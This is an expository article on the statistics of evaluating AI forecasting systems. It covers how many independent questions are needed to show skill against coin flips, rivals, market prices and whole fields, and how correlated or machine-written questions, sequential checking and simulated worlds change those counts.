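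A ranking by edge over the market doesn't distinguish forecasts that score better than the price from forecasts that add information to it. When everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, a company that builds forecasting systems, measures the added information directly. It fits one model that predicts outcomes from the price and another that uses both the price and the forecast, then compares how much probability each gives to what happened. Adding any variable, even pure noise, improves the fit a little, so the preprint subtracts 1/(2N) from the improvement, where N is the number of questions.

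Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the institute's standard battery of language models added about 0.001 on this logarithmic scale, which means they gave about 0.1% more probability to what happened. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09, or 9% more probability, in their single round. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the gap between them was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

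The superforecasters' figure probably overstates their judgment. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on nearly the same ones, most likely because the preprint uses the older price and Dominus uses the price on the due date. If so, about 70% of the superforecasters' lead over the older price came from news that the market price also reflected by the time forecasts were due.

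The low figure for AI applies more narrowly than the preprint's title suggests, because it comes mostly from standard models with simple prompts, not from systems like Cassi that search for news. Outside teams' systems with search and other tools added 0.004, about three times as much, but that difference disappeared when the preprint left out their best round. A fairer test would record the market price at the moment each forecast arrives and use earlier rounds to fix the weights for combining forecast and price. Otherwise, fresher news or a lucky choice of weights could be mistaken for skill.

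## How many independent questions establish skill

The number of resolved questions needed to show that an AI forecaster is skilled depends on what "skilled" means. Showing that it beats a coin flip takes the fewest. Showing that it beats a named rival or a market price takes more, and ranking a whole field correctly takes more still. The counts range from a few dozen questions to tens of thousands. They all assume that the questions are independent, so that luck on one is unrelated to luck on another. Tournament questions are often related, so more are needed in practice.

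### The paired-difference test

The most efficient way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions and average the difference between their scores. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of a and Ben gives it b, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ann's lead over Ben in Brier score is

(b − X)² − (a − X)² = b² − a² − 2X(b − a).

If Ann says 60% and Ben says 50%, Ann gains 0.09 on Ben when the event happens and loses 0.11 when it doesn't. These two results always differ by 2d, where d is the distance between the forecasts. If the event's true chance is p, the standard deviation of Ann's lead is therefore 2d√(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals d.

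Ann's average lead per question is (b − p)² − (a − p)². If her 60% forecast is exactly right, her lead is d², or 0.01, while luck moves the result on a single question by about 0.1.

Nobody knows p, but we can run the test without it. Lai, Gross and Shen (2012), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, point out that the difference between two scores is linear in the outcome. The average difference in observed scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true gap in accuracy, whatever the true probabilities were. They used this to show that rain and snow forecasts improved significantly when made a day closer to the event.

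The usual test declares a difference when the average lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens 5% of the time between equally good forecasters. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a difference in skill that really exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

N = 7.85 × (standard deviation per question)² / (true gap)².

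Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster says 50% while a rival is off by d. The expected score gap is then d² and the standard deviation of the score difference is d, so N is 7.85/d². Detecting the gap takes 196 questions if the rival is off by 20 percentage points, 785 if off by 10, and 3,140 if off by 5.

For the rival with a 10-point error, the 785 questions the test requires are nearly three times the 270 that give a perfect forecaster a 95% chance of finishing ahead. Finishing ahead is weak evidence of greater skill, because one of two equally good forecasters also has to finish ahead. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster leads this rival by 0.01 on average, half the 0.02 margin that MacKay suggests as a sign of real superiority, and the test would detect the difference only 17% of the time.

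### Two imperfect forecasters

Real comparisons need far more questions because neither forecaster is exactly right. Suppose Ann's errors are typically 10 percentage points and Ben's are 12, and the errors are independent of each other. Ann's average lead is 0.12² − 0.10² = 0.0044, less than half what it was before. Their forecasts typically differ by √(0.12² + 0.10²), or about 16 points, so luck also has a larger effect. Detecting Ann's lead takes about 9,900 questions.

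Fewer questions are needed if the two forecasters make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts are closer together and about 5,000 questions are enough. If the correlation is 0.8, about 2,100 are enough. Two bots that read the same news with similar language models may therefore be easier to tell apart than two people with the same difference in accuracy.

Lopsided questions can raise or lower the count, depending on how large forecasters' errors are near 0 and 100%. If every event has a 90% chance and the rival is still off by 10 points, luck affects the scores less, and the number of questions needed falls from 785 to 283. But forecasters usually make smaller errors on near-certain events. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% overstates the odds by half. The same error in the odds of a 90% event means saying 93%, or 86% if the error is in the other direction.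 Errors of that size take about 2,000 questions to detect.

Simulations give similar results. In a study published by Metaculus, Nikos Bosse simulated 1,000 tournaments in which the questions' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gave the true probability. Four others gave it with random errors in the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is far larger than one from 50% to 55%. Bosse used a paired test to compare the forecasters' logarithmic scores.

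Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster half as noisy, who was off by 6.5 points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. The formulas for the paired difference give 9% and 24%. They also imply that distinguishing the perfect forecaster from the noisiest with 80% power takes about 220 questions, and distinguishing it from the one half as noisy takes about 750. Bosse found that the test was significant less than half the time with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill.

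The same set-up shows why the forecasters should answer the same questions. With Brier scores, it takes about 800 shared questions to identify the forecaster who is off by 6.5 points. If the two answered different questions, each would have to answer more than 8,000, because one of them might get an easier set.

A reader of Metaculus's study asked whether a gap that 100 questions can't reveal matters, and Bosse answered that a consistent error of 10 points does. Both have a point, because choosing a forecaster takes much less evidence than proving that one is better. Suppose two forecasters typically differ by 10 points and a user picks whoever leads after 100 questions. The user will sometimes pick the worse one, but mostly when the gap is small. Whatever the true gap, these mistakes worsen the Brier score by at most about 0.0017 on average. A government office that must choose between two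 bots can sensibly go with the leader long before anyone could publish a claim that it is better.

### What the spring 2026 result can support

In spring 2026, the team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below the Pro forecasters over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,700 questions, or more than five years at 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year.

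The 1.25-point gap is uncertain, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on it. Detecting a true gap of 3 points would take about 290 questions, and detecting one of half a point would take more than 10,000. The season's questions are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the Pros by 20 points over 93 questions, with a standard deviation of about 42 across questions. Detecting a gap that large takes about 34 questions. The standard deviation has since more than halved, probably because the bots' forecasts are now closer to the Pros', but the gap has shrunk much faster, so detecting it now takes more questions.

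Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. A claim of parity needs a different test, which starts with choosing how small a gap counts as equal. If the bots and Pros are equally good, showing that the gap is less than 2 points either way takes about 700 questions.

The average score is a better guide to accuracy than the number of questions won, though counting wins might seem quicker. A forecaster can win most questions and still be less accurate. Someone who says 5% about events with a true chance of 10% scores better than someone who says 10% nine times out of ten, but loses more on the tenth than they gained on the other nine. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each one. But the bots' wins were often larger than the Pros', so the average score and the count of wins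 support different conclusions.

Rare large errors can make a short record misleading. In 2024, one of Metaculus's own bots gave a 1% chance to a music award outcome that the typical bot put at 62%. The event happened, and the bot lost 383 points on that question. A bot that made such a mistake once in 300 questions would lose an average of about 1.3 points a question to such mistakes, as much as the whole spring gap. A 99-question season would have a 72% chance of containing no such mistake, and both the bot's average and its interval would then look too good.

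Metaculus checked whether this kind of distribution undermines the paired test by comparing it with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the original questions at random. The two methods mostly agreed, though the paired test's intervals were slightly wider. For the bot that made the music award mistake, the interval was −14 to 28 with the paired test and −8 to 20 with bootstrapping. That mistake didn't affect either interval, because the Pros hadn't answered the award question. Neither method can account for a rare, large error that isn't in the data.

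Questions that resolve early can also bias a new track record. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that each ask whether something will happen within ten years, with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two have resolved, both "yes", because a question can resolve "no" only at the deadline. On those two, a forecaster who correctly said 20% gets a worse Brier score (0.64) than one who said 50% (0.25). Leaving every question out of the score until its scheduled end date avoids this bias but makes the wait longer.

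### Beating a coin flip or a market price

A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate needs fewer questions to show skill against a coin flip when the forecasts are further from 50%, because the paired difference is larger. If every forecast is 80% or 20%, 56 questions are enough. Forecasts of 70% or 30% require 165 questions, and forecasts of 60% or 40% require about 750.

This test is very easy to pass. If only a fifth of a tournament's events happen, someone who forecasts 20% for every question will also pass it after about 56 questions, without knowing anything about any particular event.

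*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores AI forecasters against prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, and calculates how many questions are needed to show that a forecaster beats the price. It assumes even-odds events and forecasts that are typically 15 percentage points from the price. Detecting an average lead of 0.02 takes 348 questions, 0.01 takes 1,392 and 0.005 takes 5,567. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for forecasters who are better than the price. A two-sided test raises them to about 440, 1,770 and 7,060.

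If forecasts differ from the market price by 15 points, the larger leads are implausible, because the market would have to be badly wrong and the forecaster almost exactly right on question after question. The forecaster breaks even if the true chance lies, on average, halfway between the price and the forecast. For a lead of 0.01, the true chance has to lie 72% of the way from the price to the forecast, and for a lead of 0.02, it has to lie 94% of the way.

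By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who leads by 0.01 with forecasts 15 points from the price is overreacting, and could prove an advantage sooner by moving only 72% as far from it. The lead would rise to about 0.012, luck would affect it less, and the number of questions needed would drop from 1,770 to about 670. The forecaster has to estimate the 72% from earlier seasons, because choosing it after seeing the outcomes would count luck as skill.

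In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, three AI forecasters with real information led the price by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 questions, but none of the leads was significant. If the best forecaster's true lead was 0.005, it would need about 1,500 questions for that lead to be significant.

Questions with a market price near 0 or 100% add very little evidence. About half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%, according to Dominus. If the price is 4% and the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who knows this beats the market's expected Brier score by only 0.0004 a question, and would need about 1,500 such questions to show that advantage. A record of 1,000 market questions may therefore contain far less evidence than one would expect from its size.

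On ForecastBench, superforecasters led the market price by 0.0173 on 57 questions, and the confidence interval implies that the per-question difference has a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the true lead is 0.0173, a test with 57 questions has about 52% power, and 80% power takes 111 questions. If the true lead is half as large, 80% power takes about 440.

Because current AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, the smaller record limits how precisely they can be compared. The superforecasters' adjusted market score has a standard error of about 0.009, however many questions an AI system answers. The comparison on market questions would have 80% power only if the AI system's true lead or deficit were at least 0.024, which is more than the superforecasters' own lead over the market. The parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 can't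 become much more certain on market questions until superforecasters answer more of them.

### Ranking a field

Picking the best of many forecasters takes more evidence than comparing two. Against 299 rivals with independent 10-point errors on even-odds events, the perfect forecaster needs about 1,300 questions to finish first with 95% probability. Showing a significant lead over every rival, with a correction for 299 tests, takes about 4,800. Larger fields need only slightly more questions, in line with the logarithmic growth that Frongillo and colleagues proved unavoidable.

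Leading bots in real tournaments have much closer scores. In spring 2026, GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points and the second-placed bot 18.3. If those were their true averages and their luck was independent, it would take about 50,000 questions to show that GreeneiBot2 was better. Showing that it was better than the tenth-placed bot would take about 800, or nearly three tournaments' worth.

Organisers can avoid correcting for hundreds of tests by choosing a forecaster on one set of questions and testing it on another, as Metaculus does with its bot team. The 785 questions needed to detect a 10-point error are then enough, even for a leader picked from a large field. Next season's questions are a natural second set if the same bot enters.

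### How long a season has to be

Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences, gives another way to count questions. It is useful for judging a whole ranking because it doesn't need anybody's true error. Making a season k times as long divides the variance of luck by k and leaves the variance of skill alone. If one season has reliability r, the longer one has

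kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

To reach a target reliability R, a season with reliability r has to be R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) times as long. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long an exam should be.

The reliability reported for the Good Judgment Project was 0.65. Raising it to 0.90 would take a season about 4.8 times as long, or about 485 questions instead of 100. The gain is modest for the extra work. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen forecasters is the more skilled one 80% of the time at a reliability of 0.65 and 90% of the time at 0.90.

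The required season length depends heavily on the starting correlation. Leaderboard ranks in the same project had a correlation of only about 0.4 between seasons, which would require a season 13.5 times as long. Fantasy Premier League's correlation of 0.43 would require about 12 seasons.

The formula assumes that the added questions are like the old ones, that luck on each question is independent and that nobody's skill changes. Adding seasons breaks the last assumption. A fantasy manager's results are less alike the further apart the seasons are, and an unchanged bot falls behind newer models within months, so a bot's extra questions have to come from the same season.

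Reliability also depends on which forecasters are being compared, so a figure from one group doesn't apply to another. If the Good Judgment forecasters had differed in skill only half as much, one season's reliability would have been 0.32 instead of 0.65, and reaching 0.90 would have taken 19 seasons. A tournament that admits only good forecasters lowers reliability in the same way, because their skills differ less.

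The opposite holds for bot tournaments, which include many weak entrants. Six of the ten best bots on 198 of the spring questions were also among the ten best on the other 99. If the underlying correlation between scores on the two sets is between 0.75 and 0.87, reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes only about 180 to 400 questions. One tournament of 300 questions can therefore rank the field as a whole quite well, although ordering the top two bots would take tens of thousands.

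### Starting from comparable forecasters

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new questions needed to establish skill. The simplest way to use it is to combine two seasons. Wilson reports that the bots were 0.26 points behind the Pros in summer 2026, with a standard error of a little over 3. Weighting each season by its precision puts the bots 1.0 points behind overall, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. This interval is only slightly narrower than the spring one, and the calculation treats two different teams of bots as one forecaster.

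A new forecaster has no earlier seasons, but similar forecasters do. A Bayesian estimate starts from their average and moves towards the newcomer's own results as they come in:

estimate = (N × own average + M × average of similar forecasters) / (N + M).

N is the number of questions the newcomer has answered, and M is the number of questions the earlier evidence is equivalent to. M equals the variance of luck per question divided by the variance of true skill among similar forecasters. If similar forecasters are nearly equal in skill, M is large and the newcomer's own results get little weight at first.

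Results from Metaculus's own bots can serve as a starting point for estimating a new bot's skill, because these bots share a prompt and differ mainly in the language model. The twelve best in spring 2026 averaged 7.5 points against the rest of Metaculus's bots, and luck had a standard deviation of about 31 points per question. If true skill among bots with leading models has a standard deviation of 2 points, this earlier evidence counts as much as about 250 questions answered by the new bot. If a bot with a new model then averages 12 points on its first 100 questions, its estimated skill is 8.8 points, with a standard error of 1.7 instead of 3.1. Reaching the same precision from the bot's own results alone would take nearly 350 questions.

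The 2 points are an assumption. The twelve bots' averages had a standard deviation of 1.6, less than the 1.8 that luck alone would produce, but picking the top twelve makes any group look more alike than it is. The 7.5 is also a little too high, because these bots led partly through luck. A new model may be a bigger change than the last one was. If its skill could easily differ from theirs by 3 points, the earlier evidence is equivalent to only about 110 questions.

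Earlier evidence can also increase the number of questions needed. Most AI systems on ForecastBench do worse than the market price. Suppose that systems like a new one are on average 0.01 worse than the price, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that luck has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. If the new system beats the price by 0.02 over its first 100 questions, its lead is just significant by the ordinary test. But the Bayesian estimate of its lead is only 0.005, with a 24% chance that it is no better than the price. If it kept leading by 0.02, it would need about 230 questions before that chance fell to 2.5%, compared with about 100 if one ignored the record of similar systems.

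The table collects the counts. Except in the last row, they give 80% power in a two-sided 5% test.

| Claim | Example | Independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a coin flip | Accurate forecasts of 80% or 20% | 56 |
| | Accurate forecasts of 60% or 40% | 750 |
| Better than a named rival | Exact forecaster against a 10-point error, even odds | 785 |
| | Errors of 10 and 12 points, even odds | 9,900 |
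| | Pros and bots, if the true gap is 1.25 points | 1,700 |
| Better than a market price | Lead of 0.02, forecasts 15 points from the price | 440 |
| | Lead of 0.01, forecasts 15 points from the price | 1,770 |
| Better than everyone in a field | Exact forecaster against 299 rivals with 10-point errors | 4,800 |
| Field ranked with reliability 0.90 | Bots in the spring 2026 tournament | 180–400 |

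A bot that answers 300 independent questions in a season can easily show that it beats a coin flip. If its forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points, it needs a true lead over the price of at least 0.024 to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats the price. Cassi, the leading AI system on ForecastBench, was ahead of the price by 0.022 in August 2026.

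## When the questions are related, or of a new kind

A season's 300 questions are rarely independent. Tournaments ask several questions about the same election, share price or war, and one event can resolve them all. If two bots disagree about who will win an election and ten questions depend on the result, the bot that backed the winner gains on the other on all ten questions because it was right about one event.

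### The effective number of questions

The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. If a record has n questions in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The divisor comes from the variance of a sum. If luck gives the result of one question variance σ², it gives the total over m independent questions variance mσ². When the questions are related, the covariance between each pair raises this to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on clustered surveys.

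| Questions | Groups | Correlation within groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 groups of 10 | 0.2 | 179 |
| 5,000 | 50 groups of 100 | 0.2 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 100 groups of 10 | 0.2 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 20 groups of 50 | 0.2 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 20 groups of 50 | 0.5 | 39 |

In the first row the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so detecting a 10-point error takes about 2,200 questions instead of 785 independent ones. Writing ten times as many questions about the same 50 events raises the effective number of questions only from 179 to 240. Without new events, it can't exceed 50/0.2 = 250.

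The correlation in the formula is between paired differences, not between outcomes. On any one question, the luck in Ann's lead over Ben is 2(a − b)(X − p), so two positively correlated outcomes tend to move her lead in the same direction only if her forecasts are both above Ben's or both below. Suppose 100 shares tend to rise and fall together. If one bot is more optimistic than another about every share, the 100 questions provide little more evidence than a single question about the whole market. If it is more optimistic about half the shares and more pessimistic about the rest, most of the shared luck cancels. The effective number of questions can therefore differ between pairs of forecasters, even when they answer the same questions.

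A shared cause can also make a worse forecaster score highest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and a third says 50% because the hidden coin could have landed either way. The third has the best average score over many repetitions of the contest but almost never wins a long one, because one of the other two forecasts always matches the hidden coin's result.

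The flips in this example have a correlation of 1/9, so 1,000 of them give about as much information as nine independent flips. A test would need about 30 hidden coins to show with 80% power that the 50% forecaster is better than the 67% one, no matter how many times each coin was flipped.

The 2024 US presidential election was like the hidden coin for anyone forecasting 2025 politics in September 2024. A bot that treated one party's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of an excellent score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because the same unknown election would still affect every period.

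### How related real questions are

Nobody seems to have published the correlation within groups of related questions for a bot tournament, but other data suggest that it can matter a great deal. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, gives an estimate for political contracts with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.75 if every trade counts as independent. Grouping the contracts into their 850 events widens the interval to 0.12 to 1.80. This is 3.7 times as wide, so the trades held roughly a thirteenth of the information that independent trades would have. For sports contracts, grouping by event made almost no difference.

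Another study of Polymarket, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), lists 32 markets that it examined one by one. Six concerned the United States and Iran and twelve the United States and Venezuela. According to the study, one underlying event drove several resolutions in each set. If each set counts as one observation, the 32 markets provide at most 16 independent observations.

The most extreme figures come from *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. A model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too. The correlation was about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increased the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models.

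ForecastBench has some of the same features. Paleka and colleagues report that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in its 2024 question bank came from one database of armed conflicts. Nearly all of those asked whether some kind of violence in a country would exceed its recent average. Each round uses only a sample of the bank, so its mix of questions can differ. But Murphy notes that the benchmark also includes questions about the same data series at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and one lasting change in a series can determine the answers to several of them.

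The simplest remedy is to average the paired differences within each group of related questions and treat each average as one observation. This works poorly when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that the usual corrections then give standard errors that are too small, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well. If three crises dominate a season, even a corrected interval is probably too narrow.

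### Writing questions by machine

More questions about new events would solve much of this, but people write varied questions slowly, and software that turns share prices or weather records into questions produces closely related ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues describe a system they built to write varied questions quickly. They work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts.

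The system started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. Language models with web access drafted 14,073 questions from them and added precise rules for resolving each. Other models rejected questions that were ambiguous, poor tests of forecasting or hard to resolve, and a last step removed duplicates. That left 1,499 questions, all written in under a week in autumn 2025 and due to resolve by the end of the year.

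Three copies of a language-model agent then looked up each outcome, and a different model broke ties. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled because the necessary data didn't exist. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions incorrectly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters rejected 8% of a sample as ambiguous or flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

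Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes, so checking them all would have taken about 325 hours. The questions did separate models of different strength, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179.

Asking more questions doesn't remove systematic errors, though. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and the resolver reverses 2% of outcomes, as it did in the checked sample. About 3.9% of such questions will resolve "yes", so a forecaster who says 5% will get a better expected Brier score than one who correctly says 2%. More questions only make this wrong ranking more certain. Paleka and colleagues prove a similar result for the logarithmic score. In their model, if 2% of resolutions are wrong, a perfect forecaster does best by never going below about 4% or above 96%.

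Having many questions also doesn't make related ones independent. The 1,499 questions fall into 12 topics, including 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme, and the average question shares its topic with about 180 others. If results within a topic had a correlation of only 0.01, the whole set would provide about as much information as 540 independent questions. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce that to 150.

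Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare random pairs of questions from each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But the outcomes of different questions can share a cause. For example, one question was whether a US government shutdown would last at least five days, and another was whether states would pay to keep national parks open during a shutdown. The shutdown that took place also stopped data collection for a question in the checked sample, which forced its annulment.

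Some types of question had predictable answers. When a question asked whether an institution's announced plan would happen within three months, the answer was almost always "no". A bot that notices this will do well without understanding any of the institutions. Thousands more questions of the same type would make its record look stronger without making it more informative.

Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but they can leak their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, as someone might have in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". Paleka and colleagues also trained a small 2021 language model on questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. Without reading any news, it chose the right one of four options up to 80% of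 the time, compared with 25% for guessing. FutureSearch's questions avoid both kinds of leak because the system wrote them before the events.

### Checking a record before it is finished

Bots' records grow every week, so a developer can keep checking and announce an advantage the first time it looks significant. This produces false findings, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions with a 5% test. When the test could stop early after 150, 300 or 450 questions, it produced a false positive 12% of the time. In some of their simulations the rate reached 15%.

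Henzi and Ziegel's remedy is to run the test as a series of bets. An observer starts with $1 and bets against the claim that an established forecaster is at least as good as a challenger, fixing each stake before the outcome is known. If the claim is true, the bets make no money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. The observer can therefore check the total after every question and stop as soon as it reaches $20.

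Suppose the established forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and the challenger gives it 70%. The challenger has the better expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 60%, halfway between the two forecasts. One of Henzi and Ziegel's bets multiplies the money by 0.65/0.60, or about 1.08, if the event happens and by 0.35/0.40, or 0.875, if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

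If the challenger is right and every such event has a 70% chance, the money typically grows by 1.6% a question and takes about 190 questions to reach $20. An ordinary one-sided test, with its length fixed in advance, would need about 130 questions for 80% power. The betting test needs more because it can be stopped at any time.

Henzi and Ziegel's test can reject only the claim that the established forecaster is at least as good on every question, so a challenger who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days could eventually pass. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test average performance instead. They calculate a running interval for the average difference in scores, which has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the record.

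They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds. By the end, the interval for the odds' advantage in Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027. It had excluded zero since about the 10,000th game, roughly four seasons in.

These tests lose power when results arrive late. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the betting test's disadvantage against an ordinary test grew when outcomes arrived two or three rounds after the forecasts. A tournament bot may face longer delays, since it can have dozens of questions open at once. Ten questions settled by one election also can't count as ten successive bets. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops tests that treat each group of outcomes as one step.

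The target also has to rise with the number of bots. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across 300 bots, the observer has to raise the target for each from $20 to $6,000, which takes nearly three times as many questions to reach.

### Further ahead and on other topics

A valid test on hundreds of independent questions measures skill only on the kind of question it used, and most tournament questions resolve within weeks or months. Among people, the ranking of forecasters seems to hold over periods of at least that length. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their lead over ordinary forecasters from a question's first week to its last, on questions that were open for about 100 days on average.

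There is little evidence on how well people forecast several years ahead, and even less for bots, whose developers will have replaced the models before the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues write that tests on past events are moving towards shorter horizons, because developers now train models on text from closer to the release date. They warn that success at short range may not carry over to long range.

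How a bot compares with the market also depends on when it makes its forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that AI models and market prices both became more accurate as the outcome approached, but the market improved faster. Some of the models it examined beat the market when the outcome was further away, but all of them lost to the market close to the outcome, when traders reacted to breaking news more quickly than the models did.

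Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that accuracy also varies by topic. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), four models from 2026 had an average logarithmic loss of 0.576 on climate questions and 0.737 on commodities, where lower is better. Always answering 50% on yes/no questions gives 0.693, so if the commodities questions were yes/no, the models did worse than that. This could reflect the difficulty of beating commodity markets more than any particular weakness of AI.

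### Rare events and simulated worlds

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test because the events seldom happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test forecasts on computer simulations instead, including a city-building game and FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They pause a simulated world, give a language model a written report on it, and ask what will happen. They then replay the world 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers to estimate how likely each outcome was.

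In the city game, the 24 models' error in forecasting quantities such as population rose from 0.028 at three game years ahead to 0.050 at ten. All 24 overestimated rare events, giving them average probabilities between 5% and 30% when the true average was 1.5%, and all did worse than a constant forecast of 5% would have.

A related error appeared in forecasts of real data, US measles cases from 1928 to 1962. The models gave values that they estimated the outcomes had a 25% chance of exceeding, but outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded them 82% of the time. In that test, all 28 models gave values that were too low. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' values 56% of the time.

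Skill in one setting predicted skill in another only some of the time. Models' scores across the simulations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their scores on Metaculus's leaderboard but only 0.37 with their scores on ForecastBench. More capable models did clearly better in the city game (a correlation of 0.80 on ordinary yes/no questions) but hardly better in FreeCiv (0.18). *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which also uses FreeCiv, argues that more capable models forecast worse when it matters most. FreeCiv has long, stable trends that a war or conquest can suddenly break, and a model that is too sure of the trend will do badly when that happens.

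These results probably understate what the best bots can do. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings. The models also saw only a summary of the world, though its full state determined the true probabilities.

### Conditional questions and AI progress

A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Policymakers often need answers to such questions. In the November 2026 research agenda, Alexander puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and plan a new benchmark within months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

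Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts in FreeCiv by telling each model one true fact about the future and asking it to revise its forecast. Where the fact mattered, models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average the revisions did not improve their scores. The models' average error was 0.119, while a historical frequency that ignored the fact had an error of 0.064. A forecaster who knew the true probability beforehand and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015. Most of the models' error therefore came from misjudging the game, so this test is weak evidence about their conditional reasoning.

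Another problem is telling cause from effect. The economy might do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy had helped the Democrats win. Alexander suggests having an AI forecast every combination of the relevant factors (1,024 cases for ten yes/no factors) and then comparing cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

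Researchers can directly test forecasts of a policy's effects in a simulation, by reloading a saved world and changing one thing. When Lee and colleagues added a vaccination campaign to a simulated epidemic, all 23 models they ranked did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Even without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. Among 17 models that also had ForecastBench scores, the correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether a good record on ordinary questions predicts skill at judging a policy's effects.

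The agenda also covers whether AI can forecast its own progress, which good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. As an example, Alexander cites the 5% chance that top forecasters gave AI in summer 2026 of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. A single miss at 5% proves little, since one such event in twenty should happen. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but unexpectedly fast progress could explain all of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of misses on independent questions.
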